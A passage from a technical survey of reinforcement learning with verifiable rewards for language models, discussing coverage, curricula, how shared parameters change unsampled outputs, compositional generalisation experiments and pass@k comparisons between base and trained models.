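$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,q)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

This works even for long outputs, whose probabilities are tiny under both policies, because only the ratio matters. If the target is the base model restricted to the one-in-a-million behaviour, every output the target can produce has a ratio of a million. The profile is then 1 for any $N$ up to a million and 0 above that.

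Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ outputs and keeps the best. They say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary for methods like GRPO. The best-of-$N$ result doesn't apply directly to these methods, because the model changes during training and successes on one prompt can help on another.

Their work also shows why a lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee a better starting point for reinforcement learning. The KL divergence from the data to the model is the average log ratio, while the coverage profile describes the tail, where the rare good outputs are. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept falling but coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage predicted the success of repeated sampling better than KL divergence did.

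### Making a rare behaviour easier to reach

A developer can often avoid the long wait by rewarding a more common step towards the behaviour. Suppose each of the six choices has its own pair of scores, and the developer rewards only outputs that get all six right. Raising the probability of getting each choice right from 10% to 90% then takes about 108,000 steps under the plain exact gradient.

Now suppose the developer rewards the first choice alone until it reaches 90%, then the first two together, and so on. Each stage begins with a success rate between 6% and 10%, so a group of 16 samples has at least a 62% chance of containing a success. The six stages take about 100 steps. By the start of the sixth, the probability of the full behaviour has risen from one in a million to about 6%, although no reward has yet required it. The method doesn't work for a behaviour that depends on a single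 one-in-a-million token, because there are no intermediate steps for a checker to recognise.

*Curricula* apply this idea to problems of increasing difficulty. They depend on easier problems requiring some of the same choices as harder ones, and on the network carrying those choices over. Cai and colleagues built a curriculum for five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 solutions per problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model being trained had solved only after many attempts and ten just too hard for it to solve within 256 samples. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions and ran GRPO on a range of problems, making sure the model could already sometimes solve enough of them.

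Averaged over the five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. A small amount of help can therefore change which problems a model solves within a fixed budget, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the order of the problems from that of the teacher's solutions. The problems the model couldn't solve within the budget weren't necessarily impossible for it, because after 256 failures the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is still about 1.2%.

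Supervised examples, such as the teacher's solutions, remove the need to search for a correct output. Fine-tuning on a given text performs gradient ascent on the logarithm of its probability, as rejection sampling does, but the developer supplies the text instead of sampling it from the model. In the two-output model, this would make a one-in-a-million solution common in about seven updates. The developer still needs to have a solution, and Davis and Recht conclude that fine-tuning can't progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers.

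With *partial credit*, the checker gives some reward to incomplete solutions. If each of the six choices earned a sixth of the reward, all of them could improve at once, and the plain gradient would bring them to 90% in about 80 steps. But training can also get stuck on mediocre outputs that earn partial credit. *CoRPO* warns that with graded rewards, GRPO reinforces failed attempts that beat their group's average, which can make a model settle too early on a narrow set of outputs.

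Other methods make better use of rare successes once they have appeared. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) reports that GRPO seldom reinforced improbable correct solutions, even though nothing in its objective favours probable ones, and suggests the optimiser is responsible. It proposes ranking the solutions in each group by probability and reducing the reward of the more probable correct ones by up to about a quarter. Plyusov and colleagues tested this method on Qwen2.5-7B with groups of 8. Pass@256 was 69.1%, compared with 64.1% for ordinary GRPO and 70.5% for the base model.

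Their own method multiplies all of a group's advantages by $(1-\text{fraction correct})^\gamma$, usually with γ = 0.5, which gives relatively more weight to groups with few successes. It reached 70.3%, about the same as ordinary GRPO with groups of 32, while using a quarter of the rollouts. Both methods recovered most of what GRPO had lost, but neither exceeded the base model's pass@256 in this test. They also can't help with a behaviour that never appears, because there are no successes to weight more heavily.

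It may also be possible to stop training from eliminating useful tokens before they lead to a success. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that GRPO suppressed improbable uses of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can start a new line of reasoning. Rewarding entropy in general promoted irrelevant words as well, and made performance collapse sooner.

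One method discards tokens with less than 2% of the top token's probability as noise. It then penalises the model for lowering the probability of the remaining rare tokens when they appear in unsuccessful rollouts. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points above earlier methods, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for about 3,000 steps. In the six-choice behaviour, each one-in-ten choice would pass the 2% filter if a single alternative had the other 90%, but the filter would discard a one-in-a-million token.

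## How training changes the probability of outputs it never sampled

The waiting times for a rare behaviour assume that its probability stays the same until a rollout contains it. The claim that reinforcement learning only reweights a base model often rests on a stronger assumption, that training can make an output more likely only by sampling and rewarding it. This is nearly true of a lookup table but not of a neural network, where different outputs depend on the same parameters, so an update based on one output can change the probability of others.

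### A lookup table

Suppose a policy stores a separate score for every complete output to every prompt, and applies a softmax to the scores for each prompt. The optimiser samples an output $y$ with advantage $A$ and takes a policy-gradient step of size $\eta$. The score of each output $a$ to that prompt changes by

$$\Delta\theta_a=\eta A\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{a=y\}-\pi(a)\big)$$

Scores for other prompts don't change. On the same prompt, the score of an unsampled output with a probability of one in a million moves by about a millionth of $\eta A$, so almost all of the change in its probability comes from the softmax rescaling the probabilities to sum to one.

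Rescaling can make a large difference. Suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 90%, a right answer has 0.1%, and a great many rare outputs share the rest. If the optimiser samples the right answer and takes a step with $\eta A=1$, the wrong answer's score falls by 0.9, and each of the rare outputs becomes about 2.1 times as likely. But in a lookup table, the unsampled rare outputs all gain by the same factor, whether they are correct solutions or nonsense.

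### Shared parameters

A network computes the scores of all outputs from the same parameters $\theta$. Rewarding $y$ on prompt $x$ moves the parameters by $\eta A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)$. For a small step, the effect on any other output $y'$, on the same prompt or a different one, is

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\eta A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

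The dot is an inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case, rewarding $y$ also raises the probability of $y'$, whether or not training samples $y'$. If the inner product is negative, rewarding $y$ lowers the probability of $y'$. The formula describes a single small step, and the gradients change over a long run.

The six-choice behaviour shows how much parameter sharing can raise a success rate. Suppose a hard prompt requires all six choices, and each of six kinds of easy prompt requires only one. Training on the easy prompts raises the probability of each choice on those prompts from 10% to 90%. If the network uses the same parameters for a choice wherever it comes up, the hard prompt's success rate rises from one in a million to 53%, although training never sampled a correct solution to it. If only half of each increase in log-odds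 carries over to the hard prompt, each choice reaches 50% there and the success rate is 1.6%. If nothing carries over, the success rate stays at one in a million.

### Where probability goes when training penalises failures

When a sampled output has a negative advantage, the same equations apply with the sign reversed. In the lookup table, the sampled output's score falls, and each other output's score rises in proportion to its own probability. Most of the benefit therefore goes to outputs that were already likely. Suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 60%, another has almost 40%, and the right answer has one in a million. If the optimiser samples the 60% answer and takes a step with $\eta A=-0.1$, that answer drops to 58.1% and the other wrong answer rises to 41.9%. The right answer becomes only 0.7% more likely.

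If only one wrong answer is possible, penalizing it can eventually make the right answer common without ever sampling the right answer. With a step size of 1 and an advantage of −1 for each failure, a right answer that starts with a probability of one in a million needs about 500,000 failures to reach one half, the same number of steps it needs under the plain exact gradient. It would almost certainly have been sampled by then, so the premise nearly holds for a lookup table. GRPO makes no such update when every rollout in a group fails.

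In a network, penalising a failure also lowers the probability of correct outputs that resemble it. Suppose each of the six choices has its own pair of scores, and a rollout gets five choices right and the last one wrong. Penalising it with $\eta A=-0.1$ cuts the probability of the full behaviour from one in a million to 0.45 in a million. Penalising a rollout that gets all six choices wrong raises that probability by about 11%. Averaged over many rollouts, the changes to each choice's log-odds almost cancel, so failures add much noise and little information about which choices were right. This noise affects rare tokens most when they appear in a failed rollout, which is consistent with the finding by Huang and colleagues that GRPO suppressed improbable uses of words such as "wait".

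### Experiments in which models learned new combinations

Researchers test whether training steps in real networks carry over to new outputs by teaching a model some component skills and then checking whether reinforcement learning gets it to combine them. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing the vowels or repeating each character. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so a model could learn what they did only from training.

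They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and collected its correct answers to single-function problems whose prompts included the function definitions. In the first stage, they fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these answers with the definitions removed. In the second stage, they trained the resulting model on nested problems such as func_2(func_16(x)) and rewarded only the final answer. The test problems used functions left out of the second stage.

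| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two nested functions | Accuracy on three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two nested functions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two nested functions | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on problems that training never sampled, built from functions that training never used in combination. When the training problems included some with two nested functions, accuracy on problems with four rose from 1% to 15%, even though no second-stage run had trained on four-function problems. On problems with five nested functions, the advantage over the base model grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024 attempts.

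Training also changed the kinds of errors the model made. Yuan and colleagues had another model classify the answers to three-function problems. The base model ignored the nesting and worked on a single function in more than half of its answers. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, this error disappeared, and most of the remaining mistakes were in carrying out an individual function.

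The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. A model fine-tuned on basic skills for both tasks solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on nested string functions alone raised this to 35%. A model that had the string training but not the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) sorted solutions to Countdown puzzles by their pattern, so that 9/3 + 1 has the pattern A/B + C. They removed every puzzle built on A/B + C or its four-number extensions, such as A/B + C + D, from the training set and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the rest with GRPO. The model learned to use the missing patterns correctly, starting with A/B + C.

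The base model could already write all of these patterns, but it very rarely wrote them for the puzzles they solve, even with 512 times the training budget. Whether the learned behaviour was new therefore depends on how one defines the behaviour. The base model's effective support included writing A/B + C somewhere, but mostly not where it gives the right answer. Removing the puzzles built to need these patterns meant the model couldn't practise on them, but it could still try the patterns on other puzzles during training.

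Some combinations remained harder than others. With four numbers and division as the last operation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time when it used a pattern that divides one pair by another, such as (A + B)/(C + D). It was right 61% of the time with patterns like A/(B − C/D), where it has to write the division sign before working out the complicated divisor.

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of combination, using questions about invented biographies that needed both facts the model had memorised and facts given in the prompt. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions that needed only one kind of fact and another on questions that needed both, then tested each copy on questions that needed both.

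| Fine-tuning data | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Mixed questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Reinforcement learning on mixed questions then produced large gains in the model that had learned the two skills separately, and almost none in the model trained on mixed questions from the start. Models with only one skill did not generalise well. But the model with both skills already answered a quarter to a third of the mixed questions correctly, so training had many correct answers to reinforce.

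In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a transformer on chains of symbol-rewriting steps, which let them check every step the model later produced. Under reinforcement learning, the model first became more reliable at single steps and then began to merge several steps into one valid shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model early on but then stalled, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. After they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, it produced valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. The shortcuts also transferred to a type of problem that had never required them in training.

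Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, give conditions under which reinforcement learning makes a single step more common. Let $E$ be the event that a rollout contains the step, $R=1$ mean success, and $\Delta$ be the success rate with the step minus the success rate without it. Among successful rollouts, the step's frequency exceeds its overall frequency by

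$$\Pr(E\mid R=1)-\Pr(E)=\frac{\Pr(E)\,\big(1-\Pr(E)\big)\,\Delta}{\Pr(R=1)}$$

If a step appears in 10% of rollouts, and rollouts succeed 20% of the time with it and 10% without it, then it appears in 18% of the successes. Reinforcing those successes makes the step more likely, so a complete solution to a new problem can become likely even if training samples its steps only in solutions to other problems. But the policy must sometimes reach the step, and some rollouts must succeed. Kong and colleagues withheld a skill from reinforcement learning and then tried to restore it. Training on problems that combined the skill with others restored it, but practising it in isolation did not.

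### Experiments in which they did not

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. They first fine-tuned the model on problems with two to five steps. In the composition experiment, they then used reinforcement learning to train it on chains of three to five sub-problems, where the answer to one became an input to the next. Reinforcement learning brought large gains if the fine-tuning data included some two-part chains, but none if it didn't, even though the model could solve the sub-problems separately.

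The same paper finds that reinforcement learning did not supply a missing strategy. One model had been trained only on solutions that apply the operations in order, which is an awkward way to solve for an unknown starting number. On problems of this kind with six to nine steps, its accuracy was 10.7% before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after. Another model had been trained on both this strategy and working backwards from the result, and initially chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it when to use each, and its accuracy rose from 27.1% to 94.1%.

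Qu used two operations on five-digit strings, one that rotates the digits and one that adds three to the first digit. After fine-tuning, three small models could perform each operation almost perfectly on its own. Qu then applied the same 150 GRPO updates to versions of each model that had seen 0, 100 or 300 examples of the two operations combined.

| Model | Combined examples | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after |
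|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| | 300 | 19.2% | 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% |
| | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% |
| | 300 | 96.0% | 98.9% |

Without combined examples, none of the models solved any held-out problems before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved only Gemma, the model that had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts beforehand. The two Qwen models had mastered the components but did not improve.

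*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar failure on string functions nested four deep, where direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. After supervised training on compositions, accuracy was about 40% with all 21 functions and 48% with the 11 that preserve string length. Reinforcement learning then raised these figures to about 50% and 61%, with half the token budget of the direct runs.

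### What could explain the conflict

Much of the evidence indicates that practising components separately doesn't reliably teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills didn't reliably improve performance on combined tasks. Yuan and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained models on single functions, and suggest that *OMEGA* found little generalisation because its training never rewarded combining skills.

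This doesn't explain why Krishnamurthy and colleagues and Qu failed, since they did reward combinations. The most likely explanation is how often the base model succeeded on the training problems. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the base model was already right about 5% of the time on three-function problems. At that rate, a group of 16 rollouts has a 56% chance of containing a success, and the two-function problems used in training were easier. *Compositional Self-Improvement* started at four functions, where success was much rarer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues likewise started reinforcement learning with three-part problems, skipping two-part ones.

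Sampling settings could widen the gap. Yuan and colleagues drew 16 rollouts per problem at a temperature of 1, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues drew 8 at a temperature of 0.7. Suppose, for illustration, that at a temperature of 1 a model passes a result to the next sub-problem 10% of the time, makes the same mistake the other 90% of the time, and does everything else correctly. With the first settings, the 16 rollouts for a two-part problem have an 81% chance of including a success. With the second, the 8 rollouts for a three-part problem have a 1.4% chance. The KL penalty that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used is a less likely cause. Its coefficient of 0.05 corresponds to a β of 20, enough for strict reweighting to multiply the odds of success by almost 500 million.

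The Qwen models failed even on those of Qu's problems that had only two operations, so depth can't be the whole explanation. Qu also required every intermediate result to be right, whereas Yuan and colleagues checked only the final answer. How the models learned the components may matter too. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model for two passes on its own varied reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained theirs for up to 20 passes on 2,048 solutions in a fixed format, which may have made it unlikely to produce anything else. The experiments also differ in what counts as a component. The separate skills that Cheng and colleagues taught already involved chains of two to five facts, so their model had learned to pass a result from one step to the next before reinforcement learning began.

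The papers differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. An experiment that varied only the success rate on the training prompts would be more informative. If that rate is the cause, the model that Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained without composition examples should improve once it is trained on two-part problems that it sometimes solves.

Experiments on ordinary mathematics bear less directly on this dispute, because the models already combine many skills. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 after training on the joined problems, compared with 23.3% after training on the originals. It scored 37.9% when training started with single problems and moved on to pairs and then triples. In a separate comparison,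 reinforcement learning on ordinary problems raised the accuracy of an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model by 2.3 points on single problems and 6.6 points on joined ones, so training without deliberate combinations can help when a model already succeeds often.

### Full solutions and component skills

Qu proposes to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning from two measurements of the base model. *Full-solution support* is effective support for complete correct solutions, estimated by pass@k. *Primitive coverage* is how reliably the model carries out the component steps when a prompt gives it the current state and tells it which operation to apply. Because one unreliable step can spoil a solution, Qu takes the lowest success rate among the steps:

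$$\hat c(x)=\min_j\,q_j^{\text{exec}}(x)$$

| Full-solution support | Primitive coverage | What Qu expects |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Reinforcement learning raises pass@1 a lot and pass@k at large $k$ only a little |
| Low | High | If rollouts include some successes, both rise; if not, the model needs examples of combinations, easier problems or partial rewards |
| Low | Low | The model needs to learn the missing skills before or alongside reinforcement learning |
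| High | Low | Something is probably wrong with the measurement, or the model uses another method, a shortcut or memorised answers |

Qu also proposes giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes the solution. A large improvement suggests that the model has trouble choosing and connecting steps.

The results fit the predictions about full-solution support fairly well. With 300 combined examples, Qwen3-1.7B started with a pass@64 of 89.3%, and reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 by more than twice as much as its pass@64. With 100 examples, its pass@64 rose from 18.0% to 48.2%, so after training it could solve many problems within 64 attempts that it couldn't before.

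The case for the second measurement is weaker, and Qu concedes that the experiments don't show it improves predictions once full-solution support is known. Versions of the two Qwen models with neither combined examples nor full-solution support failed whether they had mastered one operation or both. Models that had learned only rotation and then saw 300 combined examples still scored between 0 and 1% when tested on addition alone. Yet they used addition in some complete solutions, a skill the isolated test had missed, and reinforcement learning raised their pass@1 from under 1% to between 17% and 40%.

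Examples of combinations were more effective when models had already learned the component operations. After 100 such examples, the models that had learned only rotation still solved none of the held-out problems, while those that had learned both operations solved between 4.6% and 54.8%. In these experiments, component skills seem to have helped mainly by making complete solutions easier to learn, which gave reinforcement learning successes to reinforce.

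### Tokens that can never be the most likely

Shared parameters can also stop a token from becoming common. A softmax with finite scores gives every token positive probability, but training may still be unable to make a given token the most likely one. In the usual output layer, the network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, and each token $i$ has a vector $x_i$. The token's score is the dot product $h\cdot x_i$, sometimes plus a constant for that token.

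Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional vectors −1, 0 and 1. Their scores are $-h$, 0 and $h$, where $h$ is the model's hidden state after reading the text. The middle token is most likely when $h$ is zero, where all three tokens have a probability of one third. At any other $h$, one of the outer tokens is more likely than the middle one, so no text can make the middle token more likely than both of the others.

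*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proves the general result. The *convex hull* of a set of vectors is the smallest convex region that contains them all. If a token's vector lies inside the hull, it is a weighted average of the vectors at the corners, so, ignoring the constants, the token's score is the same weighted average of the corner tokens' scores. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so some other token always scores at least as high, and the inner token's probability can never exceed one half. If each choice in the six-choice behaviour depended on such a token, the behaviour's probability could never exceed 1.6%.

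The added constants can loosen this limit. In the three-token example, adding 5 to the middle token's score would let its probability reach 98.7%. But in a model that Demeter and colleagues checked, the constants were small, averaging −0.13 for the inner words.

Demeter and colleagues tested for the effect in small language models trained on Wikipedia text. They identified inner words approximately because computing the exact hull was too slow. They then found the highest probability each word reached anywhere in the training text, and averaged the top 500 of these peaks for inner words and for the other words separately. In a recurrent network with 50-dimensional vectors, the average was 0.004% for inner words and 44.3% for the others. With 200 dimensions, it was 0.113% and 99.0%. In a stronger type of model, the average for inner words rose from 0.4% at 50 dimensions to 40.0% at 200. More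 dimensions leave more room to place words on the hull, although Demeter and colleagues expected larger vocabularies to offset some of this.

Later work suggests that the limit seldom matters in practice. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public language and translation models for tokens that no input vector could make the most likely. They found such tokens in only 13 models, and the tokens were very infrequent. Reinforcement learning can also remove the limit for a token by moving its vector out of the hull, but only if it updates the output layer.

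## What repeated sampling shows before and after training

Researchers usually test the reweighting claim by sampling many outputs from a model before and after RLVR and counting the questions each version solves. Most of these questions come from test sets that aren't used in training, so RLVR can change the results on them only through shared parameters. The counts measure effective support but provide no information about exact support.

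### Where the base model overtakes the trained one

Yue and colleagues compared RLVR models with the models they were trained from in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained by reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning. The programming and visual reasoning models started from versions that were already fine-tuned. In mathematics, the largest $k$ was 128 or 1,024, depending on the benchmark.

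On every mathematics benchmark, the trained model was ahead at $k$ = 1, and the base model overtook it when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k$ = 128. Two models with especially strong results on AIME 2024 started up to 30 points ahead of their base models on that benchmark but ended behind them. The curves for programming and visual reasoning were similar.

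Curves can cross this way only if training makes success more likely on some questions and less likely on others. Suppose a base model solves each of two questions 10% of the time, and training changes the rates to 80% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 40%, but the base model scores higher when each question gets seven or more attempts. With 64 attempts, the base model scores 99.9% and the trained model 53%.

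The lists of solved problems are consistent with this. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

To follow the change over time, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and kept another 821 for testing.

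| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training questions | Pass@256, training questions | Pass@1, test questions | Pass@256, test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The fall on the training questions is more surprising, because training rewarded success on those questions. The net loss is about 58 of the 2,000.

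Yue and colleagues state that base models consistently outperform RL-trained models at large $k$, but their figures contain exceptions. When they trained the same model with six algorithms, three of the trained models scored slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the test questions, and all six did on MATH500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. On MATH500, the GRPO model was ahead of the base model after 150 steps but had dropped below it by step 300.

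Yue and colleagues also tried to find the cause of the losses. Drawing 32 rollouts per question during training instead of 8 raised pass@128 slightly. Adding a small KL penalty, which is supposed to keep a model close to its base, left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably. Trained models also produce less varied outputs, so they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, but this closed only part of the gap.

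### Questions gained and lost

A benchmark average can hide gains and losses that cancel out, so Wu and colleagues compared the base and trained models question by question. They counted a question as preserved if both models solved it at least once, as an expansion if only the trained model did, as shrinkage if only the base model did, and as out of support if neither did. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per question for most of the mathematics comparisons, 1,024 or 2,048 for most others, and 256 for the OLMo-2-1B comparison.

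Their main example is ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that went through an unusually long run of GRPO on several kinds of task.

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
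| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but some of these differences could be due to chance. If training had left every success rate unchanged, a question solved by only one version of a model, before or after training, would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split as uneven as ProRL's 175 losses to 48 gains would practically never happen, while one as uneven as Phi-4's would happen about one time in three, and OLMo's about one time in seven. The evidence for a net loss is therefore strong for ProRL and the 7-billion-parameter models and weak for Phi-4 and OLMo.

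Of ProRL's 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. On a question where the base model failed 2,048 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 0.15%. A gain on such a question shows that the probability of a correct answer has risen past some threshold below 0.15%, but doesn't show that it started at zero.

Wu and colleagues also tested the models on tasks from Reasoning Gym. In hard graph colouring, where a solver must give connected points different colours, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles in one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every puzzle. Training therefore made a correct answer eight times as likely on a single attempt without changing effective support as measured with 2,048 attempts.

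On leg counting, by contrast, the base model overtook ProRL when both had more attempts. The task asks for the total number of legs in a list of animals. ProRL scored 28% to the base model's 4% with one attempt, but the base model scored 40% to ProRL's 30% with 1,024. ProRL's score hardly changed after the second attempt, so it seems to have solved each question either almost always or almost never.

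Lucky guesses may explain some of these losses. The answer is a whole number in leg counting and a word such as "aunt" in family relationships, another task with a large loss. A base model that gives more varied answers will guess more of these correctly. The same applies to AIME 2024, where the base model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and an earlier version of ProRL solved 83.3%.

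A correct answer is much less likely to be a guess when it is a long decimal or a working program. On a task that involved computing powers of numbers, the base model solved every question within 32 attempts, while ProRL solved 90% within eight attempts and no more within 1,024. On one set of LiveCodeBench programming problems, the earlier version of ProRL failed on 21 that the base model had solved and solved 10 that the base model had not.

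On three tasks, ProRL still led the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. The best example is boxnet, a planning task, where its lead grew from 7 percentage points at one attempt to 11 at 1,024 and 15 at 16,384. On one-dimensional pattern puzzles, it led by 68% to 57% at 2,048 attempts. On graph colouring with 20 vertices, its lead narrowed from 88% to 0% at one attempt to 100% against 90% at 4,096. Wu and colleagues suggest that ProRL may have become better at combining steps it could already do separately, or at writing answers in the format the checker accepts.

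Some of the curves behind these comparisons have an odd shape. In the 20-point task, the base model's score rises from 36.6% at 512 attempts to 40.6% at 1,024 and 76.2% at 2,048. If all the samples come from the same model under the same settings, each extra attempt adds less on average than the one before, so the last 1,024 attempts should have added at most about 8 points. They added 36. The later samples may have come from a different batch or different settings, so it is uncertain how many attempts the base model needs to catch up.

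Training doesn't have to reduce coverage. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning and by DAPO, and drew 256 samples per question on six mathematics benchmarks. Across five of them, fine-tuning gained 97 questions that the original model had missed and lost 46 that it had solved, while DAPO gained 45 and lost 110. On the sixth, AIME 2024, neither method changed the total by more than one question. DAPO was still better with a single attempt, scoring 40.8% on Minerva against 36.0% for fine-tuning, but with 256 attempts it scored 55.2% against 66.9%. The comparison isn't quite even, because fine-tuning gives the model worked solutions, while DAPO trains it only on whether its own answers were right.

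### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

If base models often reach the right answer by luck, their lead at large $k$ is weak evidence about their reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by reading solutions to questions that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, each model had 25 such questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its questions, and the trained model for 23.

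The AIME 2024 analysis covered 18 of the 30 problems, excluding those the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. The base model answered seven of the 18 correctly only on rare attempts. It had a valid solution for five of these, none for one, and an ambiguous one for the last because it skipped steps. The trained model had valid solutions for four of six. The sample is small, but it suggests that the base model's rare successes include real solutions.

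Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) took a less favourable view of the base model in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought behind it are correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, with up to 1,024 attempts per question. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to grade each solution several times, and checked some of its grades on the hardest problems by hand.

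On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model as usual. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$. The 2025 result is more useful because the exam took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The trained model's lead was small on MATH500 and AMC 2023, another set of competition problems, because the base model soon found valid solutions too. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because many of its questions are about physics and need answers in a freer form than the training problems.

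The judge is the weakest part of this experiment. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, and the two models write at very different lengths. Wu and colleagues measured average answer lengths on AIME 2024 of about 1,250 tokens for the base model and 6,900 for the trained one. A judge that marks short solutions as incomplete would give the trained model a higher score even if both models' ideas were equally good. Wen and colleagues report that the gap appears whether they require one favourable verdict, a majority or all of them, but a bias that affects every verdict could produce a gap under all three rules.

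They also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let $v$ be the share of outputs with valid reasoning. Suppose valid reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $a$ and flawed reasoning with a lower probability $b$. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage of an output with valid reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-v)(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive, so training makes valid reasoning more common. If $v$ is 20%, $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 10%, then 26% of outputs have the right answer, and 69% of those have valid reasoning.

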